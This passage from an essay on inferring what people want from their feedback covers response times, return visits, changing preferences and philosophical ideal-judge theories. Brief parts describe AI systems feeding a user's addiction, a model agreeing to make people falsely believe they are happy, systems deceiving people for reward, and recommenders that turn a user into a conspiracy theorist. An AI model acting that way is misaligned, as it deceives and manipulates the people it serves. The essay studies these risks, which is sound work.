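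Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on real response times. In an earlier experiment, 98 people had made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a payment of 10 after a delay of between a day and a year. The researchers summarised people's preferences with two weights, one for the extra money and one for the delay. They treated each pair of weights as an arrow on a graph and measured how far an estimate was from the target by the angle between their arrows. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate was about 4 degrees from the target, while the estimate from choices alone stayed between 6 and 7 degrees away.

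This is an improvement, but it does not correct for present bias. The target was the average of the preferences that a Bradley-Terry model inferred from each person's choices, so it included any present bias in those choices.

The pooled morning and evening answers about the article and the clip split evenly, but under the drift-diffusion model they would come about 8% faster than an indifferent person's. From these response times, the learner could tell that the even split concealed two opposed preferences, but not which of them was the mistake.

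Response times could even make the estimate worse. If people choose a tempting clip without thinking, their speed implies, under the drift-diffusion model, that they want it very much. Interpreting quick choices correctly would require knowing which ones were impulsive, and that is part of what the system has to infer.

### Whether the person came back

People may think more carefully about opening an app than about continuing to scroll. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has just finished a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

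In their model, a user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. Each item in a feed is worth v to the thoughtful side until it has had enough, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. The impulsive side goes on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the thoughtful side is still interested. Every item also costs W, the value of what the person could be doing instead. On average, a session then has the following length and net value:

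items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 3 and W = 1. A feed with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 holds people for 5 items on average, as does a feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.75, but a session is worth 7 to them on the first feed and 1 on the second. Swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of session lengths, so a platform can't tell the two feeds apart from session lengths alone, however many it records.

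In this model, a platform that maximises session length can do a lot of harm even if it only wants to please its users. Suppose it makes the second feed steadily harder to put down. Sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.8, when a visit is worth nothing. Above 0.8, users quit altogether, and the platform could not have predicted this from the earlier figures.

The platform can use the number of visitors to help judge how valuable its feed is. This relies on the model's assumption that a person's thoughtful side decides whether to open the app and correctly foresees how much time the impulsive side will waste. With the numbers above, the feed worth 7 attracts anyone whose time is worth less than 2.4 per item, and the feed worth 1 attracts only those whose time is worth less than 1.2. If a change lengthens sessions but drives some people away, Kleinberg and colleagues would suspect that it has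 made the feed more compulsive and less valuable.

People also open apps on impulse, however. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, allow for this by assuming that impulse and lasting value both bring people back, but that the effect of impulse fades sooner. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while:

rate of visits = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

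Here μ is a base rate, the sum runs over all earlier sessions, and s is the time since each one. A session triggers on average α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through lasting value, depending on how its content matches the person's impulsive and considered tastes. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly these two effects fade. In most of the experiments, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so one unit of time after a session, the impulsive effect is at 2% of its initial strength and the lasting-value effect is at 37%.

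Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data on visits would reveal both sets of tastes if the two effects fade at different rates, the content varies enough, and the content of a session does not depend on when the person visited before. Many recommender systems would break the last condition because they choose content based on what a user has been doing.

In simulations, recommending items by their estimated lasting value achieved the highest value possible. Recommending them by a mixture of both tastes, a stand-in for ordinary engagement, achieved little more than half that value when the tastes conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same rate, the learner could not separate them.

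The amount of data needed is a practical obstacle. To test different rates of fading, the researchers used about a million sessions from a single simulated person. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to supply that many. They suggest pooling users who behave alike, but a pool of people with different tastes would bring back the problems of pooled feedback.

No one has yet tested whether the method finds what real people value. Platforms do use return visits, but usually as a goal rather than as evidence of what people value. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports an experiment on Pinterest in which recommendations that accounted for revisits increased the number of active users by 0.1% and time in the app by 0.39%. Neither figure measures whether people were glad they spent the extra time.

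*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are hard to learn from because they are rare and delayed, and any one recommendation is only partly responsible for them. In its data, adjusting for how much content people had seen changed several shallow kinds of engagement from a good sign to a bad one, or the reverse, but saving an item remained a good sign.

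Inferring what a person values from their return visits also requires a normative assumption. The Hawkes process separates a fast-fading effect from a slow-fading one, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow one represents what the person values. The effect of a lasting addiction would also fade slowly, but they explicitly leave addiction out of their model. The method could also undervalue an app that solved someone's problem for good, because that person would have no reason to return. The assumption may be reasonable for a news site, but it is much less so for gambling or for an assistant that people consult only when something has gone wrong.

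### Models that predict people

Large models trained on human behaviour could spare researchers from writing down every bias by hand. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented one such model, Centaur, in *Nature*. They further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it generalised to some new tasks. Critics doubt that it thinks as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, for example, pointed out that it can recall far longer strings of digits than a person can.

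Even a flawless Centaur would leave the main problem of reward learning unsolved, because a model can predict a mistake without identifying it as one. Shah and colleagues also ran their joint learner without the near-optimal starting point and used it to predict an optimal person's moves after the walls in the grid had changed. It was right 72% of the time, more often than any other method, but the rewards it had inferred earned less than 3% of the maximum. The exact planner was right only 26% of the time, but its rewards earned 98%. (Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores.) Anyone who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would have picked one of the worst at inferring rewards.

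An accurate predictor could still be useful when combined with other assumptions. In the gym example, seeing how the person's behaviour changed with the delay before the benefits arrived was enough to distinguish two reward functions, given the right discount function. A model that reliably predicted behaviour in new conditions could replace some of those experiments, which would be slow and expensive with real people.

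Language models can also predict what people would call a mistake. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes how this changed her view. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it couldn't predict that anyone would care. By 2024, Google's Gemini could predict that the person probably would.

Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, now worries that developers do not train the system to act on this knowledge. A system could predict that people would object to an action and take it anyway because the reward model scores it highly. She gives the example of a person with an addiction who would like to quit but, in the moment, rewards answers that feed it. The system might have everything it needs to recognise this conflict and still be trained to feed the addiction. She says that keeping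 the learner uncertain about the reward function would help with accidental correlations in the feedback, but not with systematic bias.

The obvious remedy is to ask the model what people want and train on its answers. Dragan thinks this is promising, but found the answers too unstable at the time. When a model was asked whether it would make people falsely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly, it refused if it had to explain itself but agreed if it could say only yes or no. Developers already use this approach in part when they use language models as judges. The training target then includes some of the judge's knowledge, but a judge that learned from biased human ratings may repeat the bias.

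A language model could also supply the assumptions that the other methods lack. It could estimate how likely people are to regret a given kind of evening choice. Or it could identify tasks in which nearly everyone wants the same thing, so that a learner like Shah and colleagues' could start from known rewards. This approach would work best for errors that most people share and recognise.

They are less helpful for working out what one particular person wants. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the topics that 698 news readers said interested them with the ones they clicked on. For 77% of readers, the topic they clicked on most was one they had named. But on average, only 23% of the topics a reader named or clicked on were both named and clicked on. A language model could suggest plausible reasons for the difference, such as idle curiosity, an out-of-date profile or a wish to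 seem serious. Finding out which reasons applied to a given reader would still require evidence from that reader.

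## When the person's wants change

A person's feedback can be inconsistent because what they want has changed. For example, a news reader's profile may have been accurate when they filled it in, and their clicks may be accurate now, even if the two disagree. The methods so far look for a single reward function behind all of a person's feedback and treat every departure from it as an error, including those caused by a change in what the person wants.

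Suppose someone tells a music app in January that they love jazz, but by June they are skipping every jazz track. If they had heard little jazz in January and have since found they don't enjoy it, the app should trust the later feedback. If they now listen mostly at work, where jazz distracts them, both pieces of feedback are accurate and the app should take the circumstances into account. If their taste has changed, the app can simply follow the new taste, but when someone's politics or ambitions change, it is much less clear that the new wants should replace the old ones.

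### Finding out what one likes

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that observes someone who is still discovering their own preferences, such as a film viewer trying different genres. The viewer finds out how good each film was, but the program observes only which films the viewer chose.

One version of the model assumes only that the viewer's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Their total regret after T choices is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. The program simply copies them. At each step it predicts a reward of 1 for the genre they chose last time and 0 for every other genre, so it repeats each of the viewer's mistakes one step later. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its arbitrary first guess costs at most 1, which gives

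program's total regret ≤ 1 + f(T)

For example, if a viewer loses 30 in total over 1,000 evenings by watching the wrong genres, an app that recommends the previous evening's genre loses at most 31. In tasks with many situations, the program can copy the person's last action in each one, and the number of situations then replaces the 1 in the formula.

The program can find the best genre in this way without learning what the others are worth. Someone who watches a thriller every night has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, or if the two are worth the same. Whatever the program estimates, it will be wrong by a fixed amount per step in at least one of these cases, so its total error can grow in proportion to T. This would matter if the thrillers ran out and the app had to choose between comedies and documentaries.

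The other version assumes that the viewer chooses according to the Boltzmann model, using their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates converge to the true rewards. The program counts how often the viewer has chosen each genre and inverts the Boltzmann formula to estimate the differences in reward. Suppose a viewer splits their first 100 choices evenly between two genres, then realises that one has a reward higher by 1 and picks it 73% of the time. The program estimates the difference at 0.89 after 1,000 choices and 0.99 after 10,000, because the first 100 choices make up a smaller and smaller share of the counts.

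The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the viewer's estimates converge to the true rewards. The program never observes those rewards, so it can recover only the estimates that the viewer eventually settles on. If the viewer settled on a gap of 0.5, the program would recover 0.5 too, even if the true gap were different. Convergence to the true rewards is plausible for films, which people enjoy or don't enjoy straight away, but less plausible for exercise, whose benefits come later. Cotet and colleagues found that people underweighted delayed points, and did so more with practice.

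The assumption about regret has a similar weakness. A gym member who would be better off exercising but always goes home loses the same amount on every visit, so their average regret never shrinks. These results cover ignorance that goes away with experience, but not a lasting bias. Like Hong and colleagues' guarantee, the guarantee for the Boltzmann version also gets weaker as the person's choices favor one option more heavily.

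### Passing states

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that found that hunger and arousal reliably alter how impatient people are and how they judge risks. Current reward-learning methods would record such an effect as a change in the person's reward function. Carroll and colleagues think it generally shouldn't count as one. For example, someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten it hasn't changed their opinion of breakfast.

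*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes someone who prefers lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. On Monday, a friend offers to deliver a tub on Friday and asks which flavour to bring. The person should choose chocolate, even though they would rather have lemon that day. They value the pleasure of eating equally all week, and only the flavour that provides it changes. A learner can represent this with one reward function by including the day in its description of the situation.

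This works because the person on Monday and the person on Friday agree about what should happen on each day. Similarly, a hungry person and a full person can agree that people should eat when hungry. But the morning and evening answers about the article and the clip conflict over the same evening. Recording the time of day would let a learner predict both answers, but not decide between them.

A temporary state can also affect what people say about the future. If a hungry person orders next week's groceries, the order may reflect their current hunger rather than their hunger next week. To correct for this, a learner would need data on how hungry the person was when ordering and an estimate of how hungry they will be when they eat.

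If the learner treats the person's beliefs as part of the situation, and the reward depends on them, an AI system could get more reward by deceiving the person. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. They point out that this is a normative choice, and they doubt that anyone can fully separate preferences from everything else that affects an evaluation.

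### Several reward functions in one person

When the answers conflict and neither looks like an error, one can give the person a different reward function for each cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues do this by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, which has a single fixed reward function. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

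M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of situations the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each state θ covers everything in the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions the AI system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the situation from s to s′ and the person's cognitive state from θ to θ′.
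- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person in state θ assigns to that change in the situation.

The AI system's actions can change the person as well as the world. The reward function a person has in one state can also score what happens while they are in another. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives doing nothing a reward of 10 and showing him the theories a reward of −100, and he would want the system to leave him alone even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Once influenced, he gives doing nothing −100 and showing him the theories 100, and he would want the system to show them to him again if he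 ever lost interest.

A natural way to combine the two is to score each step by the reward function Bob has at that moment and add up the scores. Over H steps that start in his natural state, constant inaction earns 10H. Constant influence earns −100 for the first step and 100 for each of the others:

−100 + 100(H − 1)

Over one step, inaction yields a total reward of 10 and influence yields −100. Over two steps, the totals are 20 and 0. Over three, they are 30 and 100, and influence's lead keeps growing after that. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this objective.

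The totals over ten steps show how much depends on whose reward function one uses.

| Reward function that scores the steps | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's | 100 | −1,000 |
| Influenced Bob's | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| The one Bob has at each step | 100 | 800 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The ice cream example is not ambiguous, because lemon on Monday and chocolate on Friday is best under both reward functions.

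Adding up the rewards also assumes that a point is worth the same to both Bobs. If a learner fits a reward function to each Bob separately, the two functions share no common scale or zero point. Suppose the learner rescales them so that each Bob's least favourite action earns 0 and his favourite earns 1. Ten steps of inaction now earn 10 and ten steps of influence earn 9, and inaction stays ahead by 1 however many steps the system plans for.

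A defender of the sum might say that if the influence were terrible for Bob, his −100 would be a much larger penalty, and would grow with the time he spent as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers until the sum favored the influence again, and the two versions of Bob could keep countering each other with larger numbers forever.

All this assumes that both reward functions are known. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that changing reward functions are harder to estimate than a fixed one, because the ambiguity can arise again at every step. Existing methods limit this ambiguity by assuming a particular pattern of change, such as a random drift, or by assuming that the learner knows how many distinct sets of rewards there are. Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing many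 people, assuming that different people can share a cognitive state and change in the same ways.

A person may not have a single reward function, even within one cognitive state. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. People also often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want partly creates the answer.

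### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can do nothing or nudge her to work out, which energises her. When she is tired, she rates inaction 10 and a nudge −100. When she is energised, she rates inaction −100 and a nudge 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

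Most people would find the nudge easier to defend than the conspiracy theories. The nudge may be paternalistic, but Diana's preferences when energised plausibly represent what she wants better than her preferences when tired. Hardly anyone would say the same of Bob's preferences after he has been influenced. Yet any rule that uses only the reward functions and how actions change the person must treat the two cases alike. If the right choice is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, every such rule gets at least one case wrong.

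In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the learner is given a person's behaviour but can't work out the reward behind it. Here the AI system is given the reward functions for every state and the ways its own actions would change them, but it still can't determine which one to optimize.

One objection is that the examples leave out what makes them different, which is that conspiracy theories are mostly false while exercise usually does people good. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could find and include everything relevant in an open-ended setting such as social media. They seem right about that, but a designer could distinguish Bob from Diana by including just one more fact, such as whether a change in someone's wants depends on false information. So the examples show that reward numbers alone cannot identify the true reward, but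 they don't rule out identifying it with other information.

### Why one larger reward function does not help

Carroll and colleagues prove that, once someone has decided how to score a whole course of events, a single reward function can always cover both of Bob's states if it depends on everything that has happened to him. They add the full history to the description of the situation, set the reward to zero at every step but the last, and make the last reward equal to the chosen score. An ordinary reinforcement learning system that maximises this reward will therefore maximise the chosen score.

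The proof works for any score. Three steps of influence could score 100 at the end (the sum of Bob's rewards at the time), −300 (natural Bob's verdict) or 300 (influenced Bob's verdict). Each choice gives a consistent reward function, and the history gives no reason to prefer one. A changing person's true reward could therefore have this form, but a designer would need to know how to weigh the person's different states before writing it down.

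### Whether one self has priority

Some philosophers doubt that any of a person's successive selves has the authority to decide for the others. As Carroll and colleagues explain, Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that people can't judge their lives from outside time, because they make every evaluation at a particular moment. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices such as whether to become a parent, where people can't fully know in advance what the experience will be like and it may also change what they care about. Carroll and colleagues read Paul as concluding that there is no rational basis for such choices.

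Pettigrew describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. If he accepts, he can never cancel. He wants to accept, but he knows that once retired he will prefer to give the money to his children. Neither preference has to come from a mistake, a temptation or a mood, so a learner that corrected every bias in Fernando's feedback would still find two conflicting preferences. Elicitation doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone has to decide at what age to ask him.

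Pettigrew grants that we could settle every case by giving priority to the self whose values are objectively correct, but he finds such a strong form of objectivism implausible. Objectivism would also be of little use to a learner, because if the true reward is whatever is objectively best for Fernando, his feedback is only indirect evidence of it.

Another reply is to give priority to what people want to want. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more for frivolity. By this standard, he should spend time with a more playful friend and let his tastes shift. The standard might also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, if tired Diana wishes she were keener on exercise and natural Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. DR-MDPs cannot express such wishes directly, because their reward functions score events in the world and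 not changes in the person. But these wishes often change along with the wants they concern. Influenced Bob may be proud of having seen through the official story, in which case he and natural Bob differ both in what they want and in what they want to want.

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad is not a safe test either. Pettigrew shows that the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" relies on the wrong comparison. Influenced Bob judges both his new life and his old one by his new values. The right comparison is between how he rates his new life and how he would have rated his old one if he had kept it, and Natural Bob would have been content with that life too.

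Pettigrew also considers scoring each moment by the person's values at that moment, as in the sum that favoured influencing Bob. One objection concerns Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will care a great deal about having written a book and very little about the process. Once the book is finished, she will no longer care about having written it. She would never get what she wants at the time she wants it, so the sum counts against writing. But spending years working towards something one values is surely not irrational.

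The other objection is that the sum makes it too easy to replace one's values. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values fairly well, or a police officer, which would gradually make her value conformity more. The police job would suit her later values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones, so the sum is higher if she joins the police. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to replace that value with any that is easier to satisfy.

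Pettigrew's own solution is that the present self should decide on behalf of all the person's selves, much as a chief executive decides for a company. Each self scores the whole course of events, and the present self takes a weighted average:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

The weights α depend on how closely each self is connected to the present self, through shared memories, beliefs and values, or because one self has benefited from the other's sacrifices. So no self has sole authority, but a person can still choose rationally.

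In Bob's case, the formula's weights determine whether influence scores higher than inaction. Let his present self have weight w, and let the influenced selves share the rest. Over ten steps, constant influence scores −1,000w + 1,000(1 − w), while constant inaction scores 100, because all his selves then remain natural. Influence scores higher if w is below 0.45. With equal weights for all ten selves, w is 0.1, and the average for constant influence is 800, the same as the sum.

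Weighting selves by how connected they are could also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Energised Diana presumably has nearly all the memories, beliefs and values of tired Diana, so she would get a large weight. A Bob who had adopted a new worldview would get a smaller one. This seems sensible, but it uses information that the reward numbers don't contain, and someone must still decide how much each kind of connection counts.

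Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward but raise two problems. If Bob recalculates the weights at each decision, he may abandon earlier plans. They also doubt that one can separate his present reward function from his weights, since natural Bob's −100 may already include how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist. Pettigrew anticipates the second objection and distinguishes what a person values at a given time from the values they should use to decide. Someone who measures rewards from feedback would struggle to tell the two apart, because an answer to "what should the system do?" could express either.

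### Keeping up with change

A cautious designer might fix the system to the person's present wants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how this could affect people who use a personal AI assistant constantly. At each step, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the actual values. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate, because the assistant influences its user, and a fraction w of the way towards the values that best suit current social conditions.

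Suppose conditions change by a steady amount v per step. Leaving out random variation and the influence of other people, these rules imply that the user's values end up behind by

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant's influence, the lag would be v/w. If α and λ are equal, the assistant doubles it. If the assistant updates its picture ten times more slowly than that, the lag is 11v/w. Users may not notice, because in this model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

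The model is a good argument against an assistant that is both influential and slow to update. It doesn't show that later values are better, because it defines utility as fit with social conditions, and Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claim. If conditions rewarded belief in conspiracy theories, natural Bob would be the one who had fallen behind under this definition.

Kanwal and Tran propose that designers judge how a person's wants change instead of choosing one set of wants to satisfy. Changes should be coherent, rest on sound information, avoid manipulation and have the person's approval on reflection. These criteria give a reason to protect Bob and perhaps to nudge Diana. They help less with Fernando, who may come to put his children first for good reasons and without interference. Both of his preferences would pass the test, and an AI system managing his pension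 would still have to decide how much to give away.

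## Feedback from an ideal state of mind

If people's answers depend on their state of mind, a designer could look for the best state of mind and use the answers people would give in it, which is the purest form of the elicitation route. A person who knew everything relevant, thought clearly and felt no temptation would answer the question about the article and the clip, and their answer would count as their true reward. Philosophers proposed judges of this kind long before reward learning existed, mostly to explain what makes an action right or a life good.

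### Four ideal judges

Roderick Firth suggested in 1952 that an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no interests or passions that bear on the case, and is otherwise an ordinary human being. In 1959, Richard Brandt described a judge who is closer to a real person. Carroll and colleagues quote a description of this judge as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal.

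Both judges were meant to settle moral questions, and their impartiality makes them unsuitable for reward learning. An impartial judge would give Fernando's children no more weight than strangers, so the judge's answer would reveal little about what Fernando himself wants to do with his pension.

In Peter Railton's version, from 1986, a person's own good is what they would want themselves to want if they saw their situation with full and vivid knowledge and made no errors of reasoning. The double "want" matters because a fully informed version of the person already knows what the article contains and would gain nothing from reading it, so they might pick the clip for themselves. They could still want their less informed self to want the article. Rosati (1995) calls such views "Ideal Advisor" theories and includes those of John Rawls and Brandt.

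Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, changes the person the most. His subject is what a superintelligent AI should do for humankind as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same thinking can apply to one person. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is really in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B. To find someone's volition, an AI would work out what they would wish if four things were different:

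- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They were more the person they wished to be. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That Fred would be horrified by the plan.
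- They had "grown up farther together" with other people, instead of developing alone.

| Judge | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Firth's | Knowledge, imagination, consistency; personal interests and passions disappear | Ordinary human nature |
| Brandt's (1959) | Knowledge, imagination, calm, impartiality | Ordinary human nature |
| Railton's | Knowledge and reasoning | The person's own motivations, as far as knowledge leaves them intact |
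| Yudkowsky's | Knowledge, speed of thought, character, social experience | The starting point, and the person's wishes about how to extrapolate from it |

The more a proposal changes, the harder it is for the actual person to recognise the answer as theirs. Yudkowsky calls this distance. It is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained the answer, medium if they would first need a long education, and long if they would find the answer incomprehensible. The diamond is a short-distance case, and the murder is a medium-distance one.

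### Too much for one mind

Full information includes what each option would feel like, which a person can't always learn from a description. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the whole approach is unworkable. For example, an advisor would have to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like, but after several of them the advisor could no longer experience the next as someone who had never kissed anyone.

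Erasing the advisor's memory of each kiss before the next would keep them all fresh, but the advisor would eventually have to remember them all to compare them. It is hard to guess how someone who suddenly recalled thousands of alternative lives would judge anything, and there is no obvious reason to trust their judgment.

Sobel also argued, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limits idealisation removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do. Someone who already knew how every story ended could not value suspense as an ordinary reader does.

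These objections are strong against an advisor who must compare every life a person might lead, but much weaker when the choice is between a few familiar options. A comment in the forum discussion *Against utilitarianism* replies to Sobel with the example of two people who each live for one day. One spends it reading a good book and the other being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to have lived both days to say which is better. A person can also read an article and watch a clip in a single evening without becoming someone else, whereas becoming a parent can change who they are.

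Another reply replaces the single advisor with a group. A computer could simulate many versions of the person, each of whom has lived a different life, and let them vote and trade with one another, so that no one version would need to have all the experiences. But the result would depend on how many votes each kind of life received, and choosing those numbers is the same problem as choosing the weights in Pettigrew's average.

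### Whether the ideal self speaks for the actual one

Even a perfect advisor might have no authority over the person they advise. Rosati argues, in Norlin's (1995) summary, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If learning everything would turn a sociable person into a recluse, it isn't clear why they should take the recluse's advice. Murphy compares this worry to a familiar objection to Rawls's theory of justice. The theory relies on an agreement between imaginary people, and critics ask why that agreement should bind real ones.

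Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with their current motivations, although people have ideals that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the ideals can count as motivations too. On this view, if Giang is serious but would like to care more for frivolity, Giang's advisor would take that wish into account. This answers the objection about ideals, but the advisor might still lose the wish after learning more.

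In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) came to defend using informed desires against some of these doubts, though he did not claim to have answered them all. He points out that people who have never tried butter pecan ice cream needn't feel alienated from it if they would like it. We ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse their advice on the grounds that the resulting desires would be foreign to us. He seems right about ice cream and restaurants, where the person keeps their tastes and learns how to satisfy them, but the recluse has different tastes.

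Yudkowsky accepts a limit of this kind between friends. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering with others for their own good. He makes an exception for a machine powerful enough to grant any wish, because granting Fred a catastrophic wish would not help him, even if he had dismissed the warnings. An app that chooses between articles and clips is much more like the helpful friend than like this machine.

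### Why idealise at all

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that people's desires determine what is good for them should prefer idealised desires to actual ones. As Sobel reports it, Enoch compares idealising desires to checking a watch's batteries, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right. Enoch suspects that theorists who idealise desires either assume an independent truth about what is good for people or adjust the conditions until they like the results.

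Sobel replies that a person can be right or wrong about what the options are like, independently of which one they should prefer. To find out someone's favourite ice cream, an experimenter might have them clean their palate between flavours, keep them equally hungry for each one and vary the order. None of these steps requires a prior view about which flavour should be the favourite. Similarly, someone who longs to marry their high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible, wants the marriage they imagine rather than the one they would get.

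Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, so philosophers have not settled the question. Sobel's reply helps a designer by limiting what to change about the person. The designer may change anything that helps the person see the options accurately, but should not try to improve their character. For example, Fred should learn where the diamond is before choosing a box, but he doesn't need to become a better person first.

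However, one state of mind is not always more accurate than another. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose free snacks for delivery at a set time a week later. They were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks when they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, explain that hungry people can imagine future hunger more vividly. Brandt's judge has to be both calm and vividly imaginative, but the calmer workers in this experiment probably imagined future hunger less vividly.

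The same difficulty affects the choice between the article and the clip. Temptation may distort the person's answer in the evening, but they don't know exactly how tired they will be until then. An ideal judge would have the knowledge the person has in the evening and the detachment they have in the morning, but nobody has observed what this person would choose in that state.

### The rational person inside

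Many behavioural economists use a version of the ideal judge called preference purification. When someone's choices are inconsistent, they treat some of them as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. In one proposal that Infante and colleagues review, a doctor has an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about medical risks. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, with terms for misjudging probabilities and for giving losses extra weight, then resets those terms to the values a perfectly rational person would have and follows the preferences that remain. A reward learner does much the same when it estimates the evening bonus and discards it.

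Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Removing the errors would reveal consistent preferences only if some process in the person had already produced those preferences, and economists have not said what that process is. The popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one does not identify it either. The slow system evolved later and seems mainly to help the fast one with hard problems, so there is no reason to expect that it could make consistent decisions alone.

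"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" tests the idea that a person's true preferences are those he would have in an ideal state of mind. Its example is SuperReasoner, an imaginary man who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary cafeteria customer. Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but those facts may not determine whether health or enjoyment matters more. If they don't, he still feels Joe's inclination towards the more prominent item, and he makes no mistake by following it.

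The example shows that an inconsistency can survive perfect reasoning, but not how often this happens. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial. For example, when energy companies sell an identical product, customers who choose a more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing presumably wanted the cheaper one. Fred's boxes are a similar case, because everyone agrees about what he is trying to get.

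In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is about how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. One can describe the preferences a person would have if their attitudes were coherent without supposing that a rational agent inside them has already worked those preferences out.

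This removes the implausible psychology but leaves a choice, because attitudes can usually be made coherent in more than one way. The statistician Leonard Savage had this problem with his own answers to a puzzle by Maurice Allais. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Under his own theory of rational choice, anyone with the first preference should take the 11% chance of $500,000. Savage changed his second answer after rewriting both choices as draws from the same 100 lottery tickets, but someone else could have reflected just as carefully and changed the first.

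### Preferences made when someone asks

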